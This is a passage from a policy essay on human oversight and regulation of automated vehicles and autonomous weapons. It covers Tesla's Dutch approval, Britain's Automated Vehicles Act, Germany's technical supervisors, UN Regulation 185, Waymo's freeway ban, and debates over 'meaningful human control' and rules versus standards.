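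The record is encouraging but limited. Zero incidents in 24 million kilometres rules out a rate above about one per 8 million kilometres, at the 95% confidence level. Fatal crashes are much rarer than that in ordinary driving, so the figures cannot show whether the system makes them more or less frequent. RDW also does not define a "relevant" incident. It says it cannot publish everything because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information, so outsiders cannot examine all the reasons the system passed.

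Evidence from the United States is less reassuring. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep or otherwise inattentive in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that owners defeat the cabin camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. The videos are weak evidence of how common this is, because people post what is unusual. But they show that some drivers can satisfy the monitor while asleep, which a test with a cooperative driver would not reveal. Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to guard against foreseeable misuse, so European inspectors could reasonably test the monitor with sunglasses and photographs.

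Some of the risk may come from the car's messages to its driver. In a letter to Tesla, Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, objected to a function that suggested Full Self-Driving to drivers presumed to be drowsy. A level 2 system depends on an attentive driver, so the car would be recommending it to the people least able to supervise it. RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so evidence about one does not transfer directly to the other.

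By September 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch approval without testing the system themselves, Popa reports. Type approval is meant to allow this, but it makes much depend on one authority's file. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. The UN forum has also adopted guidance for authorities on sharing incident data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025). Europe still has no central agency that investigates crashes involving assisted driving, a gap that ETSC wants the EU to close. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that member states may vote on EU-wide approval as early as 15 December 2026, and that Tesla now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving".

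## Road vehicles without a driver: duties moved to companies

Regulations 157 and 171 depend on a person in the driving seat whom the car can warn. A robotaxi may have nobody in that seat, or only a passenger who has never learned to drive. Someone must still be responsible for how it drives, and Britain, Germany and the UN's vehicle forum have each given that duty to a different party.

### Britain: a company answers for the driving

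Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. It divides the old driver's duties between up to three parties:

- **The authorised self-driving entity** is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Every authorised vehicle must have one, usually its manufacturer or developer, according to the law firm CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.
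- **The user-in-charge** is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. Features that drive only part of a journey need such a person.
- **The licensed operator** takes on duties for journeys in which nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive.

The user-in-charge does not commit an offence through the way the vehicle drives itself, and the Act extends this protection to the moments after a handover. If the car causes a problem and then hands back control, the person is guilty only if their driving falls below the standard expected of a careful and competent driver in that situation. Someone who takes over one second before a collision would therefore have a good defence, which makes it harder to use them as a moral crumple zone.

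Each authorisation must specify how people switch the feature on and off, and where and in what circumstances it may drive, according to *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* by the barristers' chambers 39 Essex Chambers. If a company breaks the rules, the government can impose civil sanctions or change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, with a faster procedure for urgent cases. It can also act where road users have suffered only "inconvenience" or "annoyance". The Act also includes a procedure for cars whose responsible company no longer exists.

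The government must also write a statement of safety principles. Section 2, quoted in SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, requires the principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for better road safety overall. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but its provisions on the user-in-charge did not take effect then. Carrilho reported on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026 that the scheme still needed secondary legislation and that the government aimed to have it working in 2027.

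### Germany: a person outside the vehicle

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in regular traffic since 28 July 2021, within defined operating areas. *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving*, from the German law firm Luther, explains that the law requires a natural person to act as the vehicle's "technical supervisor" and be able to intervene in an emergency. According to the Library of Congress (2021), the supervisor can switch off the vehicle or enable a manoeuvre from outside, and the registered keeper must buy liability insurance that covers the supervisor. The keeper and the manufacturer also have further duties.

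Suppose a driverless shuttle stops behind a broken-down van and proposes to cross a solid line to get past. The supervisor checks the camera images and enables the manoeuvre, and the shuttle steers itself. This is an easier job than the one in Tempe, because the shuttle stops and waits for a decision. But the supervisor can still overlook a cyclist in the images, and the shuttle cannot warn of a danger it has not detected.

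How well this works also depends on how many vehicles one person supervises. If each shuttle needs help once every four hours and each request takes three minutes, a supervisor of 20 shuttles is busy a quarter of the time, so about one request in four has to wait. With 60 shuttles, about three requests in four have to wait. A power cut that knocked out the traffic lights could leave all the shuttles needing help at once.

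### The UN rules: what the forum adopted

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). It voted on two texts with largely the same technical content but different legal effects (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

One is a UN Regulation for places that use type approval, such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. It will be Regulation 185, but it was not in force in early December despite the June vote. According to a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

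The other text is a Global Technical Regulation, under an agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template that each country can choose to turn into national law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thought the United States would almost certainly not do so. China's representative told the working party that her country was preparing a more detailed national regulation based on the draft (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

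| | Britain | Germany | UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | The authorised self-driving entity and, for some journeys, a licensed operator | The keeper, the technical supervisor and the manufacturer | The manufacturer |
| Must a human be ready to act? | Only for features that need a user-in-charge | Yes, from outside the vehicle | Only for features that need a fallback user |
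| Where may the vehicle drive itself? | In the places and circumstances named in its authorisation | In an approved operating area | In the conditions that the manufacturer has defined and the authority has accepted |
| When does it apply? | Full scheme planned for 2027 | Since July 2021 | From late January 2027 at the earliest |

### How a safety case works

Inspectors can time a warning about a driver's eyes, but no list of tests could cover everything a driverless car may encounter. The UN rules therefore rely less on pass/fail tests than on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, and monitoring of the cars in use, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*).

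A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence describes the vehicle and where it will operate, the analysis of what could go wrong, the test results and the company's management. The argument has to show that all this evidence, taken together, supports the claim of safety, as the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) puts it. A small part of one might look like this:

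1. **Claim:** the car does not drive into a lane that is closed for construction.
2. **Argument:** its cameras recognise cones and signs, and its map shows every closure that the road authority announces. Either one is enough to keep the car out.
3. **Evidence:** in tests, the cameras missed 1 closure in 100. Records show that the map missed 1 in 50.

If the two kinds of failure are independent, both safeguards fail at 1 closure in 5,000. But a crew that forgets to announce a closure may also be careless with its cones. If the cameras miss half of the closures that are missing from the map, both safeguards fail at 1 closure in 100, which is 50 times as often. Each piece of evidence would still be true, but the assumption that the failures are independent would be false. An assessor therefore has to test the reasoning as well as check the numbers, and two assessors may well differ on how thoroughly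 to test it.

The assessor also has to decide whether a car is safe enough. The UN rules require it to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They state, for instance, that its driving "shall not cause a collision", but they set no numerical limits. Proposed guidance calls the careful driver a "general concept" and lets each manufacturer explain how it applies this, without preferring any method (GlobalAutoRegs). One company could compare its car with a computer model of an alert driver, and another with crash statistics. The authority can reject a poor comparison, but the company makes the first choice, much as a commander sets the search area for a munition. *Goal-based regulation*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, warns that regulators with a broad goal may end up using whichever simple number is easiest to measure.

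They also have to agree on which facts a car must respond to. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed that the definition of "other road user" should include animals. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The group, a committee on vehicle regulations, put off the decision until its next meeting. In philosophical terms, it has to decide which normative reasons the tracking condition covers.

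### Auditing the company

A safety case describes a system at one point in time, but software and roads change. The UN rules therefore also require a safety management system, the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks from the first design until the last car leaves the road. Internal and independent auditors regularly review these procedures. The company must also monitor its cars in use, report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and learn from them.

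Under the proposed guidance, auditors would examine how a company manages the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety. Such an auditor would have had reason to question Uber's inexperienced safety manager before the crash in Tempe.

Other proposed edits would make the audit easier to pass. The guidance on one requirement said that companies should actively develop competence through structured training. The new wording focuses on whether training plans exist and are kept up to date. A second edit would replace "effective communication channels" with "communication channels". Auditors would find the new versions easier to apply consistently, because it is easier to agree on whether a plan exists than on whether it works. But a company with good paperwork could then pass even if its engineers never speak to its safety team.

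The regulation sets competence requirements for the authority that grants an approval. When Switzerland asked whether these also apply to countries that merely accept an approval, Britain's representative said they do not. A weak assessment in one country could therefore allow poorly assessed cars onto the roads of many others.

### Can a company fail an ISO standard?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published two documents that manufacturers can use. ISO 39003, from 2023, gives guidance on ethical considerations in the safety of autonomous vehicles. It recommends that manufacturers consider ethical questions when they design how a car makes decisions, but does not prescribe what the car should decide. At the crossing with the hidden kerb, a manufacturer could follow the guidance and choose either 43 or 24 km/h. Because the guidance has no requirements, a car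 cannot fail it the way it can fail a brake test.

ISO/TS 5083 is more technical. It covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, according to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*. Verification means checking that engineers built what they specified, and validation means checking that what they specified is safe on real roads. The same paper describes UL 4600, an American standard for building a safety case. An assessor could find that a company had skipped a step in ISO/TS 5083, but ISO documents are voluntary, so this has legal consequences only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires the company to follow the document.

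### California takes Waymo off the freeways

On 5 November 2026, three driverless cars belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

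The state changed Waymo's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026), so it did not need to find a driver to blame or wait until someone was hurt. The order is easy to enforce because it binds one company, anyone can see whether a driverless Waymo is on a freeway, and a single car there is a breach. The condition for lifting the order is a standard, which requires Waymo to show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions".

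An order to a company also reaches every car that runs the same software, whereas suspending the licence of one person who drove into roadworks doesn't affect other drivers. Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too and recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and the other police hand signals. At the end of November, one of the two still had no fix.

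But the same fault had occurred before. Waymo cars had driven into freeway construction zones on 18 May, and restrictions and corrective actions followed (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The company recalled thousands of cars after some had passed signs for closed ramps (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It then returned to the freeways, and in November three cars made much the same mistake. Monitoring had found the fault and the company had reported a remedy, but the remedy was found to be inadequate only when the cars again drove into a place where people work. A regulator could have asked for a demonstration on a closed road with many layouts of cones and signs before letting the cars return.

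The incidents are clear failures of tracking, because the presence of workers is a decisive reason to stay out of a lane and an officer's raised hand is a reason to stop. Any list of conditions in which no failure is acceptable should include closed work zones, however well the cars respond to everything else.

### Is a company a person who understands?

The tracing condition requires one person who has both understanding and a sense of responsibility, but Britain's authorised self-driving entity will usually be a company. Although the law can treat a company as a person for many purposes, it is less clear that a company can have the understanding the condition requires.

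Suppose a company's engineers know that its cars misread cones at night but think road safety is the legal department's job. The lawyers know that the company will have to answer for any crash but have never heard about the cones. If the company counts as the person in the tracing condition, it passes because it has both the knowledge and the responsibility, even though no single employee has both. A regulator who accepts this would approve the same split between knowledge and responsibility as between the weapon's programmers and its commanders, which the condition is meant to exclude.

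The company is probably the right party to hold these duties, even if it does not itself understand the car. No individual understands all of a modern driverless car, but a company can combine the knowledge of hundreds of specialists and keep it after they leave. It can also pay compensation that no engineer could afford, and change the software in every car, which a passenger or remote supervisor cannot do. A duty to write a safety case makes it more likely that someone will consider the engineers' knowledge about traffic cones together with the lawyers' knowledge about liability.

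Germany's rule has the opposite weakness. Its technical supervisor is a person who can be questioned after a crash. But the supervisor, who enables manoeuvres from a control room, may know little about how the software recognises cones and has no power to change it. The supervisor could have to answer for decisions the manufacturer made years earlier.

A law could combine the two by binding the company and also requiring it to name a senior manager who approves the safety case and has the power to withdraw the cars. The British Act partly does this by making it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, for which managers can also be liable. That gives managers a strong reason to be honest about what they know but less reason to find out what they don't, so an authority would still have to question the named manager about particular failures, as Pennsylvania's reviewers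 questioned companies about their test plans.

### Does a good safety record make human control unnecessary?

Waymo has published its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, Fortune reported in November.

Anyone who cares mainly about risk, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do, should take this seriously. If the figures are right, a rule that kept robotaxis off city streets until each had an attentive human supervisor would leave the driving to humans, who crash more often. The supervisors would probably add little safety, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails.

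Even if the figures are accurate, they may not settle the matter, because they compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at their phones, while Britain and the UN ask for a comparison with careful drivers. If careful drivers would have had 40 crashes where ordinary drivers had 100, Waymo's 18 would be 55% fewer instead of 82% fewer. Deaths are harder to compare. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about three in 270 million miles, too few to show a difference reliably.

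The average also combines very different roads. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025, so most of the miles probably come from city streets. A car could be much safer than a human driver in town but more dangerous next to a road crew, and the average would still look excellent. Simpson and Müller's objection to unequal risk applies here. Passengers and pedestrians may benefit greatly from robotaxis, but a construction worker who faces more danger could reasonably object, even if injuries fall overall. A regulator should therefore ask for separate figures for the groups and places most likely to face greater risk.

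A safety record also can't justify using a car on a kind of road where it has hardly driven, and a victim's relatives can't learn from it why a particular crash happened. But Sparrow's objection to weapons that leave nobody responsible is weaker for robotaxis, because they don't choose people to kill.

People also contribute to Waymo's safety record. Its managers decide where the cars may drive, its engineers correct the software, and state officials can take the cars off the freeway. The figures are good evidence against requiring a person to watch each car, but much weaker evidence against requiring people who can restrict the whole fleet, because nobody has measured how safe the cars would be without those people. The tracking condition allows for control by people who don't watch each car.

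A rule on fleet control can also include a deadline. In California, six days passed between the first cars entering the closure and the state's order. A regulator could require a named manager, within 24 hours of any car entering a closed work zone, to decide whether to keep the fleet off that type of road and to send the authority the reasons. An inspector could check the time of the decision against the car's log. The authority would still have to judge whether the manager decided well, but it could do so before another car entered a closed work zone.

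## Whether the law needs a precise definition

A regulator does not need to define meaningful human control to require a named manager to decide within 24 hours whether a fleet stays on the road. The UN's vehicle regulations do not use the phrase, but states have spent years in Geneva arguing about which adjective to put before "control". Some critics think the concept is too unclear to use in regulation, whichever adjective is chosen. Its defenders answer that the law has always relied on open words such as "reasonable", and that open wording has advantages.

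### What the critics find unclear

In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, Crootof (2016) imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X thinks it requires a person to approve each action of a weapon, State Y thinks it requires an operator who can veto the weapon's actions, and State Z thinks the weapon's original programming provides enough control. All three could agree to the same wording, and State Z would not have to change anything. Nine years later, Kozlovski still called the concept relatively vague and contested in law.

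Ekelhof, who studied military targeting through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners, argues that the debate also misunderstands what armies already do. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog follows the pilot of an F-16 sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain:

1. Before take-off, intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander approve the target. The pilot receives its coordinates, an estimate of the harm to civilians and a recommendation of which bombs to use.
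2. The pilot flies to an area from which the bombs can reach the compound, but cannot see it through the clouds.
3. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch.
4. The bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. Judged alone, the pilot looks uncomfortably like the person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on, yet the mission is routine and the aircraft has a crew. Ekelhof concludes that many people share control over an attack, and that we should ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control, anyway?* makes a similar point with an autonomous weapon that kills six noncombatants. It asks what control the operator, the designers and the planner who authorised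 the weapon for that area each had.

The F-16 case is a good objection to any definition that covers only the operator. It is a weaker objection to tracking and tracing, which also cover designers and commanders. But lawmakers who accept that control is shared also have to divide the duty. Otherwise the analyst who estimates civilian harm, the officer who chooses the bomb and the pilot may each assume that someone else has checked. Ekelhof's later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, goes further and argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to govern these weapons.

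Other critics complain that people want human control for different purposes, which require different arrangements. For example, a new law might require "meaningful human control" over software that a welfare agency uses to flag claims as fraudulent.

- If the purpose is to prevent mistakes, the agency should put staff wherever tests show that they improve the results, which may not be at the final decision.
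- If the purpose is to have someone responsible, it should name an official who knows how the software fails.
- If the purpose is to respect claimants' dignity, a person should decide whether to stop a family's income, even if the software is more accurate.
- If the purpose is to give claimants a say, they need to know what counted against them and how to challenge it.
- If the purpose is to keep the public's trust, a visible official may be enough, even one who changes nothing.

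If a law does not state its purpose, the agency can choose the cheapest arrangement, which is probably the visible official. The legislature can fix this fairly simply by writing the purpose into the law. Inspectors can then ask for error rates if the law is meant to prevent mistakes, or read the agency's letters to claimants if it is meant to give claimants a say.

Replacing "meaningful" with another adjective seems less promising. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, proposes "mindful" human control, under which the user of a weapon is present, conscious and undistracted. Holland Michel calls this standard measurable but offers no measure, and cameras that monitor drivers have shown how hard it is to tell whether someone facing forward is paying attention. A more modest and practical suggestion in the same essay is that, after an incident,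 investigators could compare the user's conduct with a reasonable standard of mindfulness and ask whether the user was attentive or trusted the AI uncritically. This standard would work much like the duty of reasonable care, provided that someone investigates enough incidents to establish what it requires.

### The case for open wording

Crootof accepts that "meaningful human control" is imprecise and thinks this may be its strength. States can often agree on a vague principle first and work out its content later. For example, they agreed that everyone has a right to life while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. A vague principle can also apply to weapons that nobody has invented yet.

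International law already restricts new weapons through imprecise principles. A weapon must not be indiscriminate by nature, and must not cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Both principles clearly forbid some weapons and clearly permit others, and states can disagree in good faith about the rest. Crootof suggests adding a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. States would apply it in their legal reviews, and their practice would gradually make it more concrete.

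One of Crootof's own examples shows that practice may not settle hard cases. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they are inherently indiscriminate. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a time, are not. The open principle did not resolve the dispute. The states that wanted a ban wrote a specific one in 1997, and the United States did not join it.

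The "floor" in Crootof's title is a limit on how states may interpret "meaningful human control", not a minimum amount of control. Attackers already have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, and no interpretation of the principle may weaken these duties. Suppose a commander can attack a target with a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. A strict reading might favour the bomber because a person stays closer to the decision, even if the munition is more accurate and needs less explosive. Crootof would reject that reading because it would put soldiers and civilians at greater risk for the sake of control.

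This limit is sensible, but it excludes only readings that demand too much. State Z, which considers programming sufficient control, can formally comply with all three duties without changing its reading. To exclude that reading, someone has to set a legal minimum for control itself.

### When a precise rule is worth its cost

Kaplow bases the choice between rules and standards on cost. A rule usually costs more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the right answer in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because everyone who wants to comply and every court that applies it has to work out what it requires. The case for a rule is therefore stronger the more often a situation recurs.

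Suppose an authority could write either a rule that sets how many seconds a car must give its driver to take over, or a standard that requires "sufficient time". The rule would cost €2 million because it requires experiments, while the standard would cost €100,000 to draft. Each time a company or a court applies the law, it would spend €1,000 under the rule and €20,000 under the standard, because experts would have to argue about what is sufficient. The rule costs €1.9 million more to create but saves €19,000 per use, so it breaks even after 100 uses. In general, a rule is cheaper once the number of uses exceeds (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*), where *R* and *S* are the costs of creating the rule and the standard, and *r* and *s* are the costs of applying each of them once.

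Handovers between cars and drivers are frequent and similar, so it makes sense to work out a numerical requirement once. Very few cars will ever meet an escaped elephant, so a general duty to drive carefully is enough for that. Attacks in war vary widely, which favours judging their lawfulness by a standard, but some parts recur. For example, every munition with a self-destruct timer needs the timer to work, so states could agree on how reliable it must be.

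The authority pays for the research behind a rule, while under a standard each company pays its own engineers and lawyers to predict what a court will decide. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires. A small company that cannot afford a team of lawyers could still understand a requirement stated in seconds.

Kaplow distinguishes when lawmakers settle a law's content from how detailed the law is, so rules don't have to be crude. A speed limit could be 50 km/h in dry weather and 30 in fog, and a limit on a weapon's search area could likewise vary with the surroundings, though someone would have to do the research for each number.

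The cost comparison changes if the technology changes quickly. If new software makes the number of seconds obsolete after 60 uses, the authority will not recover the cost of its experiments. But most of what a standard requires is settled after people have acted, which for weapons can mean after people have died. Where mistakes are irreversible, even a rough rule may be better than waiting for cases to accumulate.

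Regulators often don't know what compliance would cost companies. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) shows that a standard can help, because the regulator can watch what companies do and set more suitable requirements afterwards. Companies that guess those requirements wrong then have to pay to adjust. A company that is large relative to the market may also choose its early conduct to influence the final requirement, which it cannot do under a rule. The paper applies its model to finance, but the worry seems just as relevant to driverless cars. If a few manufacturers supply most of the vehicles, they could install modest safeguards at first and later point to them as normal practice. The few armies with advanced autonomous weapons could do the same.

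### Who would fill in the standard

Traffic cases establish what the duty of reasonable care requires, but the principle of proportionality is a closer comparison for weapons. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. After reviewing the commentaries and court decisions, Wright concluded in 2012 that nobody can define "excessive". Scholars even disagree about whether to judge an attack by what the commander believed or by what a reasonable commander would have believed. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, stresses that such duties depend on context, so an attack that destroys civilian housing is not always unlawful.

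Courts have given little guidance. Bartels explains that the principle is hard to apply on the battlefield and even harder in a courtroom afterwards. For years the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia described the principle without really applying it. It first applied it in the trial of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general whose forces shelled the town of Knin in 1995, but in 2012 the appeal judges overturned the conviction without explaining how courts should apply the principle. The trial judges had also treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges rejected this because the trial judges had not justified that distance. Anyone who sets a threshold for human control should expect to have to justify it too.

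The principle still affects what armies do. In Ekelhof's example, someone estimated the harm to civilians before the F-16 took off, and the plan included measures to reduce it. Wright argues that because "excessive" cannot be defined, there should be institutional mechanisms for assessing it. Lawmakers could treat human control similarly, requiring armies to follow a set procedure for deciding how much control an attack needs and to record their reasons. The procedure would not guarantee a good decision, but a reviewer could compare the reasons given for similar attacks.

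Weapons, road vehicles and general AI systems differ in how easily an open standard could gain content.

| Source of content | Weapons | Road vehicles | General AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and regulators | A few war crimes trials, often many years after the attack | Traffic and liability cases, and authorities that can refuse to approve a design | Little so far, since the EU's oversight duties do not apply until December 2027 |
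| Repeated cases | Many attacks, but armies keep most of the records secret | Millions of similar journeys, and investigations of serious crashes | Many decisions, but the people affected may never learn that software made a mistake |
| Shared practice | Targeting procedures within armies and alliances | UN regulations that many countries apply | A draft EU standard meant for every sector |

All three sources exist for road vehicles, so an open duty to drive as safely as a "careful and competent" human can gain a specific meaning fairly quickly. For weapons, the main source is the practice of armies. If State Z treats programming as sufficient control for 20 years, other states may accept its practice as evidence of what the standard means. An outside body that examined disputed attacks and published its reasons could counteract this, but the drafts in Geneva did not provide for one.

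General AI systems are so varied that a decision about one may be of little use for another. A court might decide how long a recruiter must spend checking a ranking of job applicants, but a company could not use that decision to work out how closely to supervise a coding agent. Regulators would therefore probably need to write separate guidance for each sector, and could speed this up by publishing the cases in which they found human oversight inadequate.

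### An open duty with a list of measures

A law can also combine the two approaches by setting a general duty and listing specific measures. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) argue that a single formula for all weapons is bound to be too permissive or too restrictive. They criticise a Dutch proposal as too permissive because it would let a weapon, once activated, act without human restraint, even among civilians. A uniform strict procedure would be too restrictive because it would treat a system that shoots down incoming rockets like a weapon that looks for targets in a town.

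In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini keep meaningful human control as a general principle and add conditional rules. Each rule sets the level of control required for a type of weapon in a particular setting. For some combinations, an operator would have to supervise the weapon's choice of targets and be able to override it. Lawmakers can then require less control for rocket defence without lowering the requirement for weapons used in towns. Combinations that the rules don't list would need a default level.

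Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and the UN's rules for assisted driving already combine a general aim with specific measures. For weapons, the general duty might already exist. Additional Protocol I requires "constant care" to spare civilians in military operations, and Hua (2020) connects meaningful human control with this duty. States that reject a new treaty could attach specific measures to this duty, which most of them have accepted.

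One risk is that people will complete the list and stop thinking. Holland Michel warns against reducing control to a checklist or to "a kill-switch that you'll never touch", and suggests interfaces that make users think before they decide, for instance by requiring them to check with another source that no civilians are near a target. This is better than a button marked "confirm", but an operator who must approve hundreds of targets a week may learn to do this check without thinking too.

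How serious this risk is depends on the legal effect of completing the list. If completing it always satisfies the general duty, companies know what they must do but have no reason to do more. If it never does, they again have to guess what the duty requires, which loses much of the saving that Kaplow describes. A reasonable compromise would be to presume that a company that completes the list has done its duty, unless it had evidence that a measure was not working. Under that rule, Uber could not have relied on its phone ban once its own videos showed drivers breaking it.

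The other risk is that the measures become outdated. The UN's vehicle forum can update its rules by vote, as it did when it amended Regulation 171 to allow more hands-off driving. In the CCW, one state could block a correction, so a list written into the main text of a treaty might last much longer than the technology it describes. Military software already raises this problem. Crootof points out that cyber attacks can happen too fast for people to approve every defensive action, so requiring approval there would be dangerous, even if it is sensible for slower weapons.

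States could put the list in an annex that is easier to amend, or give each measure an expiry date so that someone has to justify renewing it. If a measure expired before they agreed on a replacement, the general duty would still apply.

### Regulating results instead

Lawmakers could also drop the concept of meaningful human control and regulate what systems do. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Technology and Society*, 2019) raises the possibility of "meaningful human certification" instead. Under a results-based approach, a regulator would set a performance standard, test the system against it, and let the maker choose how much human supervision the system needs. This suits robotaxis, because a supervisor in every car might add little safety.

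The law can also base compensation on results. In an autonomous attack that goes wrong, everyone involved may have been well trained and well informed, and the weapon may have passed its tests. Crootof points out that if nobody acted wilfully, nobody is liable under international criminal law, even if the weapon was under meaningful human control. Crootof therefore proposes a separate system of "war torts" to deter serious violations, recognise the fault of states and compensate victims. This system would offer victims compensation, which a requirement of human control cannot guarantee, but states would have to agree to it.

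Regulating results still requires vague words. A collision is easy to recognise as a bad result, but whether civilian deaths make an attack unlawful depends on whether they were "excessive". A regulator certifying a weapon by its results would face the same difficulty as the judges in the Gotovina case. The results may also be secret, or too rare to measure before many people have used the system.

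Kozlovski argues that some decisions have no single correct result, because the reasons do not always favour one option even after someone has weighed them all properly. Suppose one job applicant has more experience, another has better ideas, and neither is better overall. Software that always picks the more experienced applicant would never make a mistake in such cases, so testing its results would find nothing wrong. But after a thousand such choices, the company would have a policy of preferring experience that none of its managers had chosen. A law could require a manager to choose the policy and explain it to applicants, and an inspector could check this by asking who decided and why.
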